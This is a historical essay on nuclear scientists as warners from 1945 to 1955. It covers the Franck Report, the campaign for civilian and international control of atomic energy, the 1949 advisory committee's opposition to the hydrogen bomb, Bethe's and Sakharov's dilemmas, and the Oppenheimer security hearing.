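The committee wanted a demonstration mainly to avoid an arms race, and none of this bears on that reason. Burr, writing in 2020, judges that the bombings hastened the Soviet project, which supports the scientists' fear about surprise use. But Soviet spies had been reporting on the American work during the war, so Stalin did not need an explosion to learn that the bomb existed. Delay would have helped the United States less than was assumed in the pessimistic half of the report, and a demonstration would have revealed less to him.

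Kutchesfahani (2020), in *Prominent nuclear scientists did not recommend the atomic bombings of Japan*, writes that Truman's administration might have prevented the bombings by heeding the Franck Report. Officials could have followed its advice, but how likely they were to do so depends on how open the question of using the bomb still was in June. Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin hold that Truman made a real choice among forms of diplomacy and warfare. Barton Bernstein replies that Truman never questioned the assumption that the United States would use the bomb, and Robert Norris that his "decision" was a decision not to override existing plans. Gest, who signed the petition, agrees with Bernstein and thinks the project's momentum was too great by 1945.

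Ralph Bard's experience suggests that Gest is right. As Under Secretary of the Navy and a member of the Interim Committee, Bard had standing that the scientists lacked. On 27 June he wrote a memorandum asking for a preliminary warning to Japan, partly to protect America's reputation as a humanitarian nation. By one account he also made his argument to Truman in person, but Bard later denied this, and the White House appointment logs support his denial. The plan did not change. Since a committee member could not secure even a few days' warning, the Franck Report would probably not have secured a demonstration if it had been delivered by a better route.

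The petition would have been easier to grant, and by the time it reached Stimson's office, Truman could have claimed to have granted most of it. On 26 July the United States, Britain and China issued the Potsdam Declaration, which set out terms for Japan and threatened "prompt and utter destruction" if it refused. The Japanese government dismissed it. The Declaration did not mention the bomb, and Byrnes had opposed a draft passage promising to keep the emperor, so the petition's signers could have objected that the terms were not public "in detail". But the petition had also asked Truman to publish his terms and wait for a refusal before deciding whether to use the bomb, and the order to bomb went out on 25 July, the day before he published them.

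## The atomic scientists' public campaign, 1945 to 1947

After Hiroshima, the people who had built the atomic bomb could address voters as well as officials. In early September 1945 Samuel Allison, a physicist who had helped direct the first test explosion, spoke to the press on behalf of seventeen of them. According to the Evening Post's *Use of Atomic Force* (1945), he said that the use of their discovery had horrified them, and that he had hoped a demonstration would be enough. He also complained about wartime secrecy, saying that if stiff censorship continued, the scientists would turn to studying the colours of butterflies.

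In the campaign that followed, the organisers kept raising both complaints. They wanted civilians, not the army, to control atomic energy in the United States, and they wanted a world authority to take charge of atomic materials and plants. They won most of the first aim within a year but never achieved international control.

### How the scientists organised

Scientists at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos formed their own associations soon after the bombings. The War Department asked them to keep quiet, and for about two months they mostly did. *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Katherine Drueding, 2004) describes the members as mainly young laboratory staff. Of the 23 delegates at their Washington office that November, six were 35 or older. Compton, Fermi, Lawrence and Oppenheimer, the four members of the wartime Scientific Panel, stayed outside the movement, though Compton and Oppenheimer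 later wrote for its book.

By the end of October, delegates from every major Manhattan Project laboratory had founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which soon merged into the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), open to all scientists and engineers. In December the Chicago group started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, edited by Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted most of the Franck Report. Its circulation reached about 16,000 within a year. The Federation and eleven civic groups also set up the National Committee on Atomic Information, which sent pamphlets and speakers to churches, unions and women's organisations. In the spring of 1946 Albert Einstein agreed to chair the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which raised money for this work. Its first appeal brought in nearly $100,000.

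The campaign's fullest statement was *One World or None*, a book of essays that came out in March 1946, cost a dollar and sold nearly 100,000 copies. Philip Morrison, who had seen the ruins of Hiroshima, described an atomic attack on New York because Americans would find it easier to picture. Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe estimated that any industrial country, including the Soviet Union, could build a bomb in about six years. General Groves and Vannevar Bush, who had overseen wartime research, expected the Soviet Union to take around twenty, according to *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace*. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, sooner than either estimate but much closer to Seitz and Bethe's.

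The book's political chapters were weaker. Szilard suggested that once a treaty was in force, the President might ask American scientists to report secret violations to the international agency, after the Espionage Act had been changed to allow it. Scientists in every country would also spend part of each year abroad, where they could report violations in their own countries and ask for asylum. Elmer Davis, who had run the wartime Office of War Information, found the contributors convincing on their own subject but complained of their "terrifying unawareness of politics". His criticism was fair to Szilard's scheme, which required Stalin to let Soviet physicists travel abroad and inform on him, but Davis offered no plan of his own.

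### Civilian control

On 3 October 1945 Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a War Department bill on atomic energy. It would have set up a part-time commission with a full-time administrator and deputy. The commission would have had custody of ores, plants, patents and technical information, and power over any research involving fission. Security breaches could have brought ten years in prison, or thirty if the offender meant to endanger the country.

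Drueding points out that the May-Johnson bill did not openly give the military control. The President would appoint the administrator, who could be an officer but did not have to be. But scientists in Chicago assumed an army man would get the post. They also objected that the bill made no allowance for a future international agreement. Howard Curtis, a physicist at Oak Ridge, said a foreign scientist who read it would conclude that the Americans "are getting ready to bomb us in a big way".

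The House committee closed its hearings after one day, having heard the Secretary of War, Groves, and the science administrators Bush and James Conant. Protests from the scientists' groups forced it to hold a second day, when Szilard and other opponents testified. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence had endorsed the bill. Herbert Anderson, a Los Alamos physicist, wrote that these worthy men must have been "duped" and never had a chance to see the bill. Oppenheimer came close to confirming this when he told a congressional committee that he did not know much about the bill, but "you could do almost anything" under it. Scientists and their supporters lobbied Congress through November, the Truman administration began to withdraw its backing, and by December opposition in the Senate had killed the bill.

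Senator Brian McMahon's rival bill included nearly everything the scientists wanted. Under it, a full-time civilian commission would be the only producer of bomb material, and any later international agreement would override the law. Truman endorsed civilian control at the end of January 1946. On 16 February, news broke that Canada had uncovered a Soviet spy ring, and letters to Congress supporting the bill dwindled almost overnight. Groves said that Senate hearings and "loose talk among irresponsible scientists" had leaked more about the bomb in four weeks than in the whole war.

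In March, Senator Arthur Vandenberg proposed a military board with the right to examine every matter before the commission. Thorfin Hogness, a Chicago chemist, went to Washington and won over General Eisenhower, the army's chief of staff, who was keen to limit military power over atomic energy. With Eisenhower's support, Hogness and Vandenberg agreed on a weaker version that confined the board to military applications. The House later passed the bill with 71 amendments. The final text left out the military members that the House had wanted on the commission, but kept the death penalty for deliberately passing on secrets and gave the FBI wide powers. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946.

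The scientists deserve much of the credit for stopping the May-Johnson bill, which had the administration's support and was moving quickly until they protested. They deserve less credit for the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, since Truman and Eisenhower both wanted civilian control and had far more influence. The Act also did not do what the scientists had hoped. In *Fallout*, a study of American responses to nuclear weapons, the historian Paul Boyer (1998) writes that it created only "the appearance of civilian control". That is a little harsh, because civilians did run the new Atomic Energy Commission, but they ran it in secrecy and built a large arsenal.

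The interest objection has some force here, because physicists who disliked army security stood to gain from civilian control whether or not it made anyone safer. Allison had said openly that they wanted to return to free research. The objection is weaker against their support for international control, because some of them were willing to make sacrifices for it. Szilard proposed that all countries forgo atomic power for ten to fifteen years to make inspection easier. In February 1946 twelve academics, including the physicist Isidor Rabi, called for a moratorium on American production of bombs and bomb material as a sign of good faith.

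### International control

In early 1946, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson, the Undersecretary of State, began to work out an American proposal. Oppenheimer was the chief scientist on its advisory board, which was led by David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority. He gave his colleagues a two-day course in nuclear physics and later persuaded them to put forward a single plan, largely his own.

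The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or control all uranium and thorium and every plant that could make bomb material. It rejected letting each country run its own plants while inspectors looked for cheating, because that would need a very large number of inspectors, able scientists would not want to spend their lives policing, and governments would resent the inspectors. Under the Authority, an inspector who found a country running its own uranium mine would know that it was breaking the agreement, without having to work out what the uranium was for. The Authority would spread its plants around the world so that no country could gain a decisive lead by seizing those on its own territory. It would also do research, partly to attract good scientists.

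The plan relied in part on "denaturing", a doubtful technique for contaminating nuclear fuel so that it would still run a power station but would not explode. Many scientists suspected that a country could easily reverse the process. A committee that included Oppenheimer found that reversing it would take special plants and years of work, but warned against relying on denaturing for even a year's delay without reasonable assurance that no such plants existed.

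The scientists' groups welcomed the report and promoted it across the country. William Higinbotham, who led the Federation, remembered that they "clasped the new bible in our hands and went out to ring doorbells". By then Truman and his Secretary of State, James Byrnes, had chosen Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier, to present the American proposal to the United Nations. Oppenheimer told Higinbotham, "We're lost."

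Baruch presented his version on 14 June 1946 and insisted that no country should be able to use its Security Council veto to block punishment for violations. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed that countries first agree to ban nuclear weapons and destroy their stocks within three months. The American plan would have let the United States keep its bombs until controls were working, while the Soviet plan would have required it to give them up before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. Nine of the twelve countries on the UN's atomic energy commission supported Baruch, but Gromyko would not give up the veto.

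In July, the scientists' technical work reached the negotiators. Members of the movement had begun studying inspection in November 1945, and a War Department committee that included some of them had continued the work. A UN technical panel drew on the committee's findings. In September 1946 the panel concluded, with Soviet agreement, that there was no technical obstacle to effective control, but it left open whether control was politically feasible. Negotiations stalled soon afterwards, and in the spring of 1948 the commission declared a deadlock.

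Smithsonian Magazine's *Atomic Energy Campaign* (2023) argues that the scientists helped make the arms race possible by not fully supporting their own campaign. This argument has some merit. News of Baruch's appointment made Higinbotham "quite sick", but neither the Federation nor any other movement group criticised it in public. They asked the public to support the plan and left the politics to Oppenheimer. But more campaigning in the United States could have changed only the American offer.

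The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *‘Oppenheimer’, the bomb, and arms control, then and now* (2023) blames America's post-war leaders, who it says rejected the scientists' warnings and sought a short-term advantage over the Soviet Union. Baruch proposed stockpiling bombs at bases for use against aggressors, and even the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought these bases were too obviously "pointed at the U.S.S.R." A more conciliatory proposal might have kept the talks going. But in August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and he was unlikely to hand his uranium mines to an authority in which other countries could outvote him.

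### What the public believed in 1946

The organisers thought that people who understood the facts would support world control. *Education for Survival*, a leaflet from the National Committee on Atomic Information, summarised their case in three points: there could be no secret, there could be no defence, and there must be world control.

In the June 1947 issue of the *Bulletin*, the first with the Doomsday Clock on its cover, Sylvia Eberhart (1947) reported how far these ideas had spread. A committee of the Social Science Research Council had planned surveys for June and August 1946, before and after the navy's bomb tests at Bikini atoll in the Pacific. The surveys combined polling with intensive interviews, and Eberhart's article relies almost entirely on the interviews. It gives no sample size, so its percentages are best read as approximate. It also doesn't compare them with opinion before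 the campaign, so they can't be used to measure how much the scientists had changed people's minds.

Ninety-eight per cent of people had heard of the bomb, and hardly anyone doubted its power. Most also accepted that there was no lasting secret. Only 2 per cent said other countries would never be able to make a bomb, and 5 per cent said it would take them ten years or "a long time", though at least a quarter gave no answer. The second proposition, that there was no defence against the bomb, had less support. A quarter agreed with it, while well over a third expected the United States to develop a defence before other countries could build a bomb. World control had the least support. A third of people could not say what the United Nations was for, and those who could were overwhelmingly against giving it control of the bomb.

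Half of those asked said they were not at all worried about the bomb, and many others were worried very little. Only a quarter said they were worried. About one in seven of the unworried said there was no threat. One of the others explained, "I pick apples and I get a dollar a bushel." Others said they could do nothing about it, they were busy, or it was a matter for the government or the scientists.

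Some of the opposition to international control came from misunderstanding, since most opponents thought it meant giving the secret of the bomb to foreign countries. More facts would not necessarily have changed their minds. Many people said that other countries would soon have the bomb, then argued a moment later for keeping it secret. Others believed that the bomb would help keep the peace because no government would dare to start a war. The scientists' success also worked against them, because people reasoned that scientists who could invent the bomb could invent a defence against it.

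The scientists' argument also had a gap. If there was no secret and no defence, Americans would one day be in danger from other countries' bombs. But a world authority was the answer only if the Soviet Union would accept and obey it, and most people in the survey did not trust the Soviet Union. Someone could believe everything the physicists said about the bomb, expect Stalin to cheat, and reasonably conclude that the United States needed more bombs.

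### The use of fear

The campaigners set out to frighten people. Boyer quotes the chemist Harold Urey, who told readers of *Collier's* magazine in January 1946, "I write this to frighten you." The office manager of the Chicago association advised a speaker to "scare them a little" and to add some scientific background. A Chicago radio programme described an atomic attack after which troops closed the city and let no one return.

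Niels Bohr disliked this approach and wanted more emphasis on what countries could achieve by cooperating. The critic Lewis Mumford thought that the more forcefully the campaigners gave their warnings, the less people listened. Lilienthal, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission by 1947, said that two years of horror stories had made it harder for people to think, and that fear was "an unreliable ally". Boyer notes that Lilienthal had his own reasons for wanting to emphasize the benefits of atomic energy.

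The scientists defended their approach by arguing that the danger was real and people would otherwise ignore it. One Manhattan Project veteran said in November 1945 that only "the preaching of doom" could rally the public. Eberhart's survey gives this some support, because so few people were worried. The campaigners also nearly always followed the frightening material with an appeal for international control, which at least gave their audience something to do.

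By January 1951 Rabinowitch had stopped believing this. Truman had approved work on the hydrogen bomb with strong public support, and some Americans wanted to use atomic weapons in Korea. He wrote in the *Bulletin* that the scientists had left the public "half-educated", because people had learned how terrible the bomb was but not that negotiation was the best way to escape it. The scientists had tried to frighten people into being rational, he wrote, and had "frightened many into abject fear or blind hatred".

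Boyer goes further and traces the arms race and the anti-Soviet hysteria of the early Cold War to the terror the scientists had cultivated. This seems too strong. After a year of campaigning, only a quarter of Americans admitted to being worried, and by Boyer's own account the movement had lost most of its influence over public opinion by 1950. The Soviet bomb and the Korean War would have frightened Americans even without the scientists' campaign. Rabinowitch's narrower claim fits the survey better. The scientists convinced people that the bomb was uniquely powerful but not that the United States should give up control of it, which together made a bigger arsenal look sensible.

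### Loyalty investigations and decline

After the Canadian spy case, opponents of the McMahon bill turned to questioning the scientists' loyalty. In July 1946 Representative J. Parnell Thomas cited a report in which investigators for the House Un-American Activities Committee said that scientists at Oak Ridge supported international civilian control, opposed army supervision and admitted communicating with people abroad. This was all true, but it was not evidence of spying. The investigators also claimed, falsely, that Oak Ridge security officers believed the country's safety was in danger.

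The Federation's leaders were alarmed enough to begin policing their own movement. Later that month, two people from the movement met the Attorney General and said they feared communists were trying to take it over. The FBI deleted their names from its files, but the historian Jessica Wang, who learned of the meeting from those files, believes one of them was Higinbotham. Two days after the meeting, the National Committee on Atomic Information fired its director, Daniel Melcher, and thirteen of its fourteen staff resigned. The committee said it wanted a better-known director, but Drueding attributes the dismissal to doubts about Melcher's loyalty.

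Before the 1954 hearing that ended Oppenheimer's government work, Edward Condon was the best-known scientist in the movement to face a public attack on his loyalty. He ran the National Bureau of Standards and had supported the McMahon bill. In 1947 Thomas, by then chairman of the Un-American Activities Committee, prompted newspaper stories casting doubt on Condon's loyalty. In a report on 1 March 1948, a subcommittee called him "one of the weakest links in our atomic security". It cited his association with an alleged spy, but had no evidence that he had taken part in any spying. It also held against him that his clearance from the Atomic Energy Commission was still pending, which was because of a backlog.

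Scientific societies defended Condon, and the Emergency Committee held a dinner in his honour. The Commission granted his clearance that July, but the House committee never withdrew its accusation. Continuing suspicion eventually drove him out of government into industry, and then into a university when his industrial work also required a clearance. Time reported in 1948 that the attack had helped scare other valuable scientists away from government jobs.

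Less prominent people had fewer defenders. John and Hildred Blewett, married physicists, waited seven months to start work at the Brookhaven laboratory before officials refused them clearance and limited them to unclassified projects. In January 1950, more than three years after civilian control of atomic energy became law, J. W. Mauchly, a designer of the early computer ENIAC, lost his clearance because someone claimed to have seen his name on a petition calling for it.

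These losses are better evidence of how officials treated the warners than of the warners' sincerity. Someone who signed a petition in 1945 could hardly have expected to lose a clearance over it in 1950. Those who kept campaigning after the attacks on Condon knew the risk, so their losses are stronger evidence of sincerity.

Historians disagree about why the movement faded. Alice Kimball Smith's *A peril and a hope* (1965) is the standard history, and Smith was close to her subjects. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, she lived at Los Alamos during the war and was later assistant editor of the *Bulletin*. In Drueding's summary, Smith thought scientists went back to their laboratories because the UN talks had failed and the Cold War proved more bearable than they had feared. Many also became government advisers, which gave them influence without a public campaign.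 The historian Peter Kuznick describes Wang's *American Science in an Age of Anxiety* as a much darker story, in which red-baiting and the promise of unprecedented funding wore down scientists' resistance to the state.

Smith's explanation better fits the order of events at the start of the decline. The Federation was $10,000 in debt by September 1946, and by March 1947, a year before the main attack on Condon, the groups had almost given up on international control. They disagreed about what to ask for next. Some wanted a world government, some wanted patience with the United Nations, and Urey was considering an alliance against totalitarian states. The Emergency Committee stopped raising money in June 1948 because its members could not agree on a public position. Wang's evidence better explains why so few scientists tried to revive the campaign. Melcher's firing shows that fear of investigation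 was already affecting the movement in 1946.

By 1948 some members were also trying to limit what the movement could say. That May, four members of an affiliated education group proposed sorting its public statements into scientific facts, disputed matters and personal opinions, and labelling the last two as separate from the organisation's views. Compton had asked for something similar in October 1945, when he urged scientists to make clear that they spoke on political questions as citizens, but few took notice.

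## Warnings from designers of the hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1961

After the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, the United States government had to decide whether to build the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon then usually called the Super. Several of the physicists who understood it best advised against building it. They held official posts as government advisers, whereas the Chicago scientists of 1945 had struggled to reach the people in charge.

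A fission bomb gets its energy by splitting the nuclei of uranium or plutonium. Above a certain quantity, called the critical mass, these metals start a chain reaction on their own. Designers have to keep the metal below that point until the bomb is fired, which limits how much they can put in it. A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy by fusing the nuclei of light elements such as deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium has no critical mass and fuses only when a fission bomb heats it to many millions of degrees, so designers can make a bigger explosion by adding more of it.

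### The advisers' report of October 1949

The General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists and engineers that advised the Atomic Energy Commission, met on 29 and 30 October 1949 to consider a high-priority programme to build the Super. Oppenheimer was its chairman, and the eight members present included Enrico Fermi, Isidor Rabi and James Conant. They did not oppose nuclear weapons in general, and they asked the Commission to study ways of making more bomb material, called for more work on tactical atomic weapons, and supported the "booster", a fission bomb with a little fusion fuel to make it more efficient.

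No member of the committee would endorse the programme for the Super. The committee explained that calculations could not settle whether a design would work, so the only way to find out was to build one and explode it, perhaps many times. It still gave a determined effort a better than even chance of success within five years. The first full-scale test came three years later, in November 1952.

The committee saw no limit to the bomb's power except the difficulty of delivering it. It expected the weapon to release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as existing atomic bombs and to devastate 20 to 100 times the area, since the area of blast damage grows roughly with the two-thirds power of the energy. Fermi and Rabi put the area at 150 to 1,000 square miles or more, far larger than any factory or base. Smaller hydrogen bombs were possible, but the committee saw no chance that they would be an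 economical alternative to fission bombs. The main reason to build the Super was therefore to destroy whole cities, and the committee wrote that using it would carry "the policy of exterminating civilian populations" much further than the atomic bomb had.

All eight hoped that the country could avoid developing the weapon, and all thought it would be wrong to commit to an all-out effort then. They wanted the government to declassify enough information to state its policy publicly. Six, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted an unqualified commitment not to build the weapon, while Fermi and Rabi wanted the commitment to depend on the Soviet response to a proposal that both countries renounce it.

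The six signers of the majority annex argued mainly from the bomb's consequences. They wrote that the dangers to mankind "wholly outweigh any military advantage". They warned that the bomb might become a weapon of genocide, that the fallout from a few of them might have global effects, and that owning one would turn world opinion against the United States. They argued that an American programme would not deter the Soviet Union from building one, and that the United States could retaliate with comparable effect using its large stock of fission bombs. They also thought that by holding back, the United States could set an example that put some limit on war.

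Fermi and Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and said its use could not be justified by any ethics that recognised people's individuality and dignity, even those of people in an enemy country. They wanted the President to tell the world that starting such a programme was wrong on fundamental ethical principles, and to invite other nations to join a pledge not to build the weapon. They thought the United States could probably detect a test by a country that broke the pledge, even without inspectors. Like the majority, they relied on the fission stockpile for retaliation.

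Fermi and Rabi thus condemned the bomb more strongly than the majority did, but committed less firmly to renouncing it. If the bomb is evil in any light, it remains so even if the Soviet Union refuses to renounce it. But their plan for dealing with the Soviet Union was better, because it offered the Soviets a proposal they could accept and included a way to detect cheating. The majority relied on the United States setting an example, which Stalin was unlikely to follow.

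### The case for building it

Edward Teller had wanted to build a hydrogen bomb since the war. He testified at the 1954 hearing on Oppenheimer's security clearance that, a few weeks after the Soviet test, he had decided to give his full attention to the thermonuclear programme, whatever the odds (*In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, abridged transcript, ed. Polenberg, 2002). He also thought the committee's advice to finish the theory first slowed the work, because people could find the right design only by testing and calculating together.

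According to Time's *A Matter of Character*, Lewis Strauss, one of the five Atomic Energy commissioners, proposed a vigorous effort to build the hydrogen bomb after the Soviet atomic test. In a November 1949 letter to Truman, he argued that the United States had to be as completely armed as any possible enemy, and that a government of atheists was unlikely to give up the weapon on moral grounds. Ernest Lawrence, who had served with Oppenheimer on the wartime Scientific Panel, feared that the Soviet Union might build the bomb first. He and his colleague Luis Alvarez pressed for new reactors to make tritium, a rare form of hydrogen that the early designs needed.

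In a report printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the commissioners told Truman that the Commission could not finally resolve the question itself. Strauss, Teller and Lawrence lobbied hard against the committee's advice, according to an online history titled *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*. On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that he had directed the Commission to continue work on all atomic weapons, including "the so-called hydrogen or super bomb".

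Strauss was probably right about Stalin. Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb who had worked on it since 1948, wrote in his *Memoirs* (1990) that Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have pressed on either way. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that drew part of its energy from fusion. In November 1955 it tested a design with no practical upper limit on its power, six years after the majority had written that it was "by no means certain" that the Soviet Union would produce the weapon within a decade.

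That does not settle whether the United States needed to build a hydrogen bomb in 1950. The committee had also argued that fission bombs were enough to deter an attack, and in November 1952 the United States exploded a fission bomb of about 500 kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT), more than 20 times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb. In 1975, the weapons physicist Herbert York judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee's opposition had been basically correct. York had been the first director of the Livermore laboratory, which designed hydrogen bombs, so he had no obvious interest in defending the committee. His verdict is easier to defend as support for a few years' delay than as support for the majority's view that nobody should ever produce the weapon. If only the Soviet Union had owned hydrogen bombs, it might have used them to threaten other countries, a risk the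 committee barely discussed.

### Hans Bethe

Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war, opposed the hydrogen bomb in public and then helped build it. He explained himself under oath at Oppenheimer's hearing, and Polenberg prints much of his testimony.

In October 1949 Teller asked Bethe to come to Los Alamos and work on the Super. Teller's technical ideas impressed Bethe, but he thought developing a still bigger bomb was "a very terrible undertaking". He and Teller went to see Oppenheimer, who seemed as undecided as Bethe. Bethe then had a long talk with the physicist Victor Weisskopf about what a war with hydrogen bombs would be like. They agreed that even if their side won, the world left afterward would not be the one they wanted to preserve, and Bethe turned Teller down.

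After Truman's decision, Bethe joined other physicists in a public statement and criticised the programme in an article for *Scientific American*. He wanted the government to try again for an agreement with the Soviet Union. He admitted at the hearing that the idea was "one of desperation", since he had thought talks about the atomic bomb hopeless. But he believed countries might find it easier to renounce a weapon that did not yet exist. He would have given the talks six months or a year. He thought some research could continue in the meantime, and that American fission bombs were strong enough to cover the risk of a Soviet head start.

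When the Korean War broke out in June 1950, Bethe offered to work on thermonuclear weapons. He said his main motive was the hope of proving them impossible, which would mean the Soviet Union could not build them either. This hope was realistic at the time. Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) described a basic question that was still open, whether a cylinder of deuterium lit at one end would keep burning along its length. As of that August, nobody at the laboratory could say whether any thermonuclear weapon was feasible.

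Early in 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that solved the problem by using radiation from a fission bomb to compress the fusion fuel before it burned. Bethe now thought the weapon was very likely possible and that the United States should have it first. He spent eight months of 1952 at Los Alamos preparing for the first full-scale test.

Until early 1951, Bethe's work was consistent with his warning. Someone who fears a weapon has good reason to find out whether it can exist, although the calculations that might rule it out may also help someone build it. When Oppenheimer's lawyer asked whether such research was indispensable to discovering what would work, Bethe at first said yes, then added that Teller had managed without it. After 1951, Bethe could justify the work only by the danger of letting the Soviet Union build the bomb first. Strauss had made that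 argument in 1949, when Bethe did not find it decisive.

Bethe did not claim to have resolved the conflict. "I still feel that maybe I have done the wrong thing," he told the hearing, "but I have done it." He also still objected to how the government might use the weapon. He gave the example of two factories in one city, which the Air Force could destroy with two well-placed 100-kiloton bombs or one 5-megaton bomb. The larger bomb would require one less flight but would release 25 times as much energy as the two smaller ones combined. Bethe preferred the smaller bombs, both on moral grounds and because of the state the larger one would leave the enemy's country in.

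His testimony makes it hard to treat his work on the bomb as evidence that he never believed his warning. He had helped build the weapon and had little to gain by admitting that he might have been wrong. Fermi also did calculations for the hydrogen bomb in 1950, less than a year after calling it evil.

### The use of the advice against Oppenheimer

The majority annex said that the hydrogen bomb should never be produced, but in 1951 Oppenheimer supported the new design, which he later called "technically so sweet" that nobody could argue about it. Lawyers questioned him about the annex's statement at the hearing. In an exchange quoted in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he agreed that the annex opposed the whole programme, not only a crash effort, but said the committee had told the Commission that its opposition could not be unqualified and permanent. The report, however, said that the majority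 wanted an unqualified commitment not to develop the bomb.

By 1953 Strauss was chairman of the Commission and was telling President Eisenhower that he did not trust Oppenheimer. That November William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. In December Eisenhower cut off Oppenheimer's access to secret information. Kenneth Nichols, who had forwarded Szilard's petition eight years earlier, set out the formal charges in a letter, *K. D. Nichols, General Manager, AEC, to J. R. Oppenheimer* (Nichols, 1953). Most of the letter concerned Oppenheimer's ties to communists. The final charge was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb on moral, technical and political grounds, continued to oppose it after Truman's decision, sent the committee's reports to senior staff at Los Alamos to turn them against it, and persuaded other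 scientists not to work on it. Nichols alleged that the opposition Oppenheimer led had "definitely slowed down its development".

Some of the evidence against this charge came from Teller, who opposed Oppenheimer at the hearing. Teller had expected Oppenheimer to talk Bethe out of joining the project, but testified that when he and Bethe left Oppenheimer's office, Bethe still planned to come. Teller believed that if Oppenheimer and others had supported the work in 1945, the country could have had the bomb about four years earlier, though he admitted that this was very much a matter of opinion. Bethe testified that there had been no delay, because nobody had a workable plan before 1951 and more staff would not have helped. When the chairman of the board pressed him, he conceded that big ideas come only when people are making a concerted effort. The committee's report itself cannot have caused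 much delay, since Truman overruled it within three months.

In May 1954, a three-man security board recommended by two votes to one that Oppenheimer should not get his clearance back. The majority, Gordon Gray and Thomas Morgan, found that he was a loyal citizen and discreet with secrets, and they accepted his right to his opinions about the bomb. But they also found that a concerted effort to build the bomb would have started earlier if he had supported it enthusiastically. They worried that he had exceeded his role as a scientific adviser by using his influence on matters where his convictions did not necessarily reflect technical judgement. This was a form of the competence objection, and they treated it as a reason to doubt whether he was safe to employ. They stated four reasons for their recommendation: "sufficiently disturbing" conduct in the hydrogen bomb programme, disregard for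 the security system, susceptibility to influence, and a lack of candour at the hearing.

Ward Evans, the third member, wrote that Oppenheimer had not hindered the bomb. He also pointed out that the Commission had cleared Oppenheimer in 1947, when it already had most of the derogatory information.

On 29 June the Atomic Energy Commission (1954) voted four to one against Oppenheimer, but on different grounds. In the majority opinion, Strauss and two others stated that the Commission had attached no importance to his opinions in the 1949 debate. They relied on "fundamental defects in his 'character'" and on his associations. Their main example dated from the war, when Haakon Chevalier, a friend who taught French at Berkeley, raised with Oppenheimer the possibility of passing technical information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused, but he waited months before reporting the approach, then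 lied to security officers about it to protect Chevalier. He had also visited Chevalier in Paris as recently as December 1953.

One of the Commission's six examples of Oppenheimer's bad character came from the 1949 debate, but it concerned his honesty. He had testified that his committee was "surprisingly unanimous". However, Glenn Seaborg, the absent ninth member, had written to him beforehand that he could not conclude that the country should not go ahead. Oppenheimer's report did not mention the letter.

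In *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, Thomas Murray (1954) separated Oppenheimer's advice from his conduct more clearly than anyone else on the side that won the case against him. Murray thought that Oppenheimer had been wrong about the bomb and that his moral opinions had no special authority. But he also thought that scientists had a right to voice moral doubts, and that a government could command a citizen's service but not his enthusiasm. He rejected the hydrogen bomb charge entirely. He still called Oppenheimer disloyal, because he defined loyalty for people in secret work as obedience to security rules.

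Henry Smyth, a physicist and the one dissenter, thought the security rules mattered only as a way of protecting secrets (Smyth, 1954). He found no sign that Oppenheimer had ever revealed one, despite years of surveillance. He called Oppenheimer's lies about Chevalier inexcusable, but they were eleven years old and he found nothing like them since. He also noted that Oppenheimer had handed over Seaborg's letter with his files, and that Seaborg had raised no objection when the committee reviewed its report in December 1949.

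The case against Oppenheimer's conduct was the stronger one, and his lies were serious, but it doesn't explain why the government acted when it did. Officials had known about the wartime episode for years. By 1953 they were working under stricter security rules and feared that Senator Joseph McCarthy would attack them for doing nothing, and Oppenheimer had made powerful enemies, partly through his advice on the bomb. The government could also have stopped consulting him without a hearing. Rabi told the board, "if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him". Oppenheimer's contract had one day left when the Commission ruled.

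Oppenheimer had given his advice in secret to the officials who asked for it, yet within five years the government was questioning his loyalty partly because of it. Advisers who saw this had a reason to avoid advice that could be used against them. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Teller testified that he would feel "more secure" if public matters rested in other hands, and scientists at the laboratory later shunned him for it.

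In December 2022 Jennifer Granholm, the Secretary of Energy, vacated the Commission's decision. The online history *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* reports that she found the Commission had broken its own rules and that this had affected the fairness of the proceeding. Her memorandum did not address the merits of the case, and it leaves open whether Oppenheimer was right about the hydrogen bomb.

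### Andrei Sakharov

Sakharov gave his warnings in a country with no public debate about nuclear weapons. In 1948 officials put him on the Soviet programme without asking him, but he worked on it with conviction because he thought a balance between the Soviet Union and the United States would make war less likely. Most of what is known about his dealings with Soviet leaders comes from his own recollections in his *Memoirs*.

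After the successful test of November 1955, Sakharov proposed a toast at the celebration dinner to the hope that their bombs would always explode over test sites and never over cities. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the officer in charge, answered with a crude joke whose point was that scientists should make the weapon strong and leave others to aim it. Sakharov already knew that he would have no say in how leaders used the bombs, but he wrote that the joke made him feel it.

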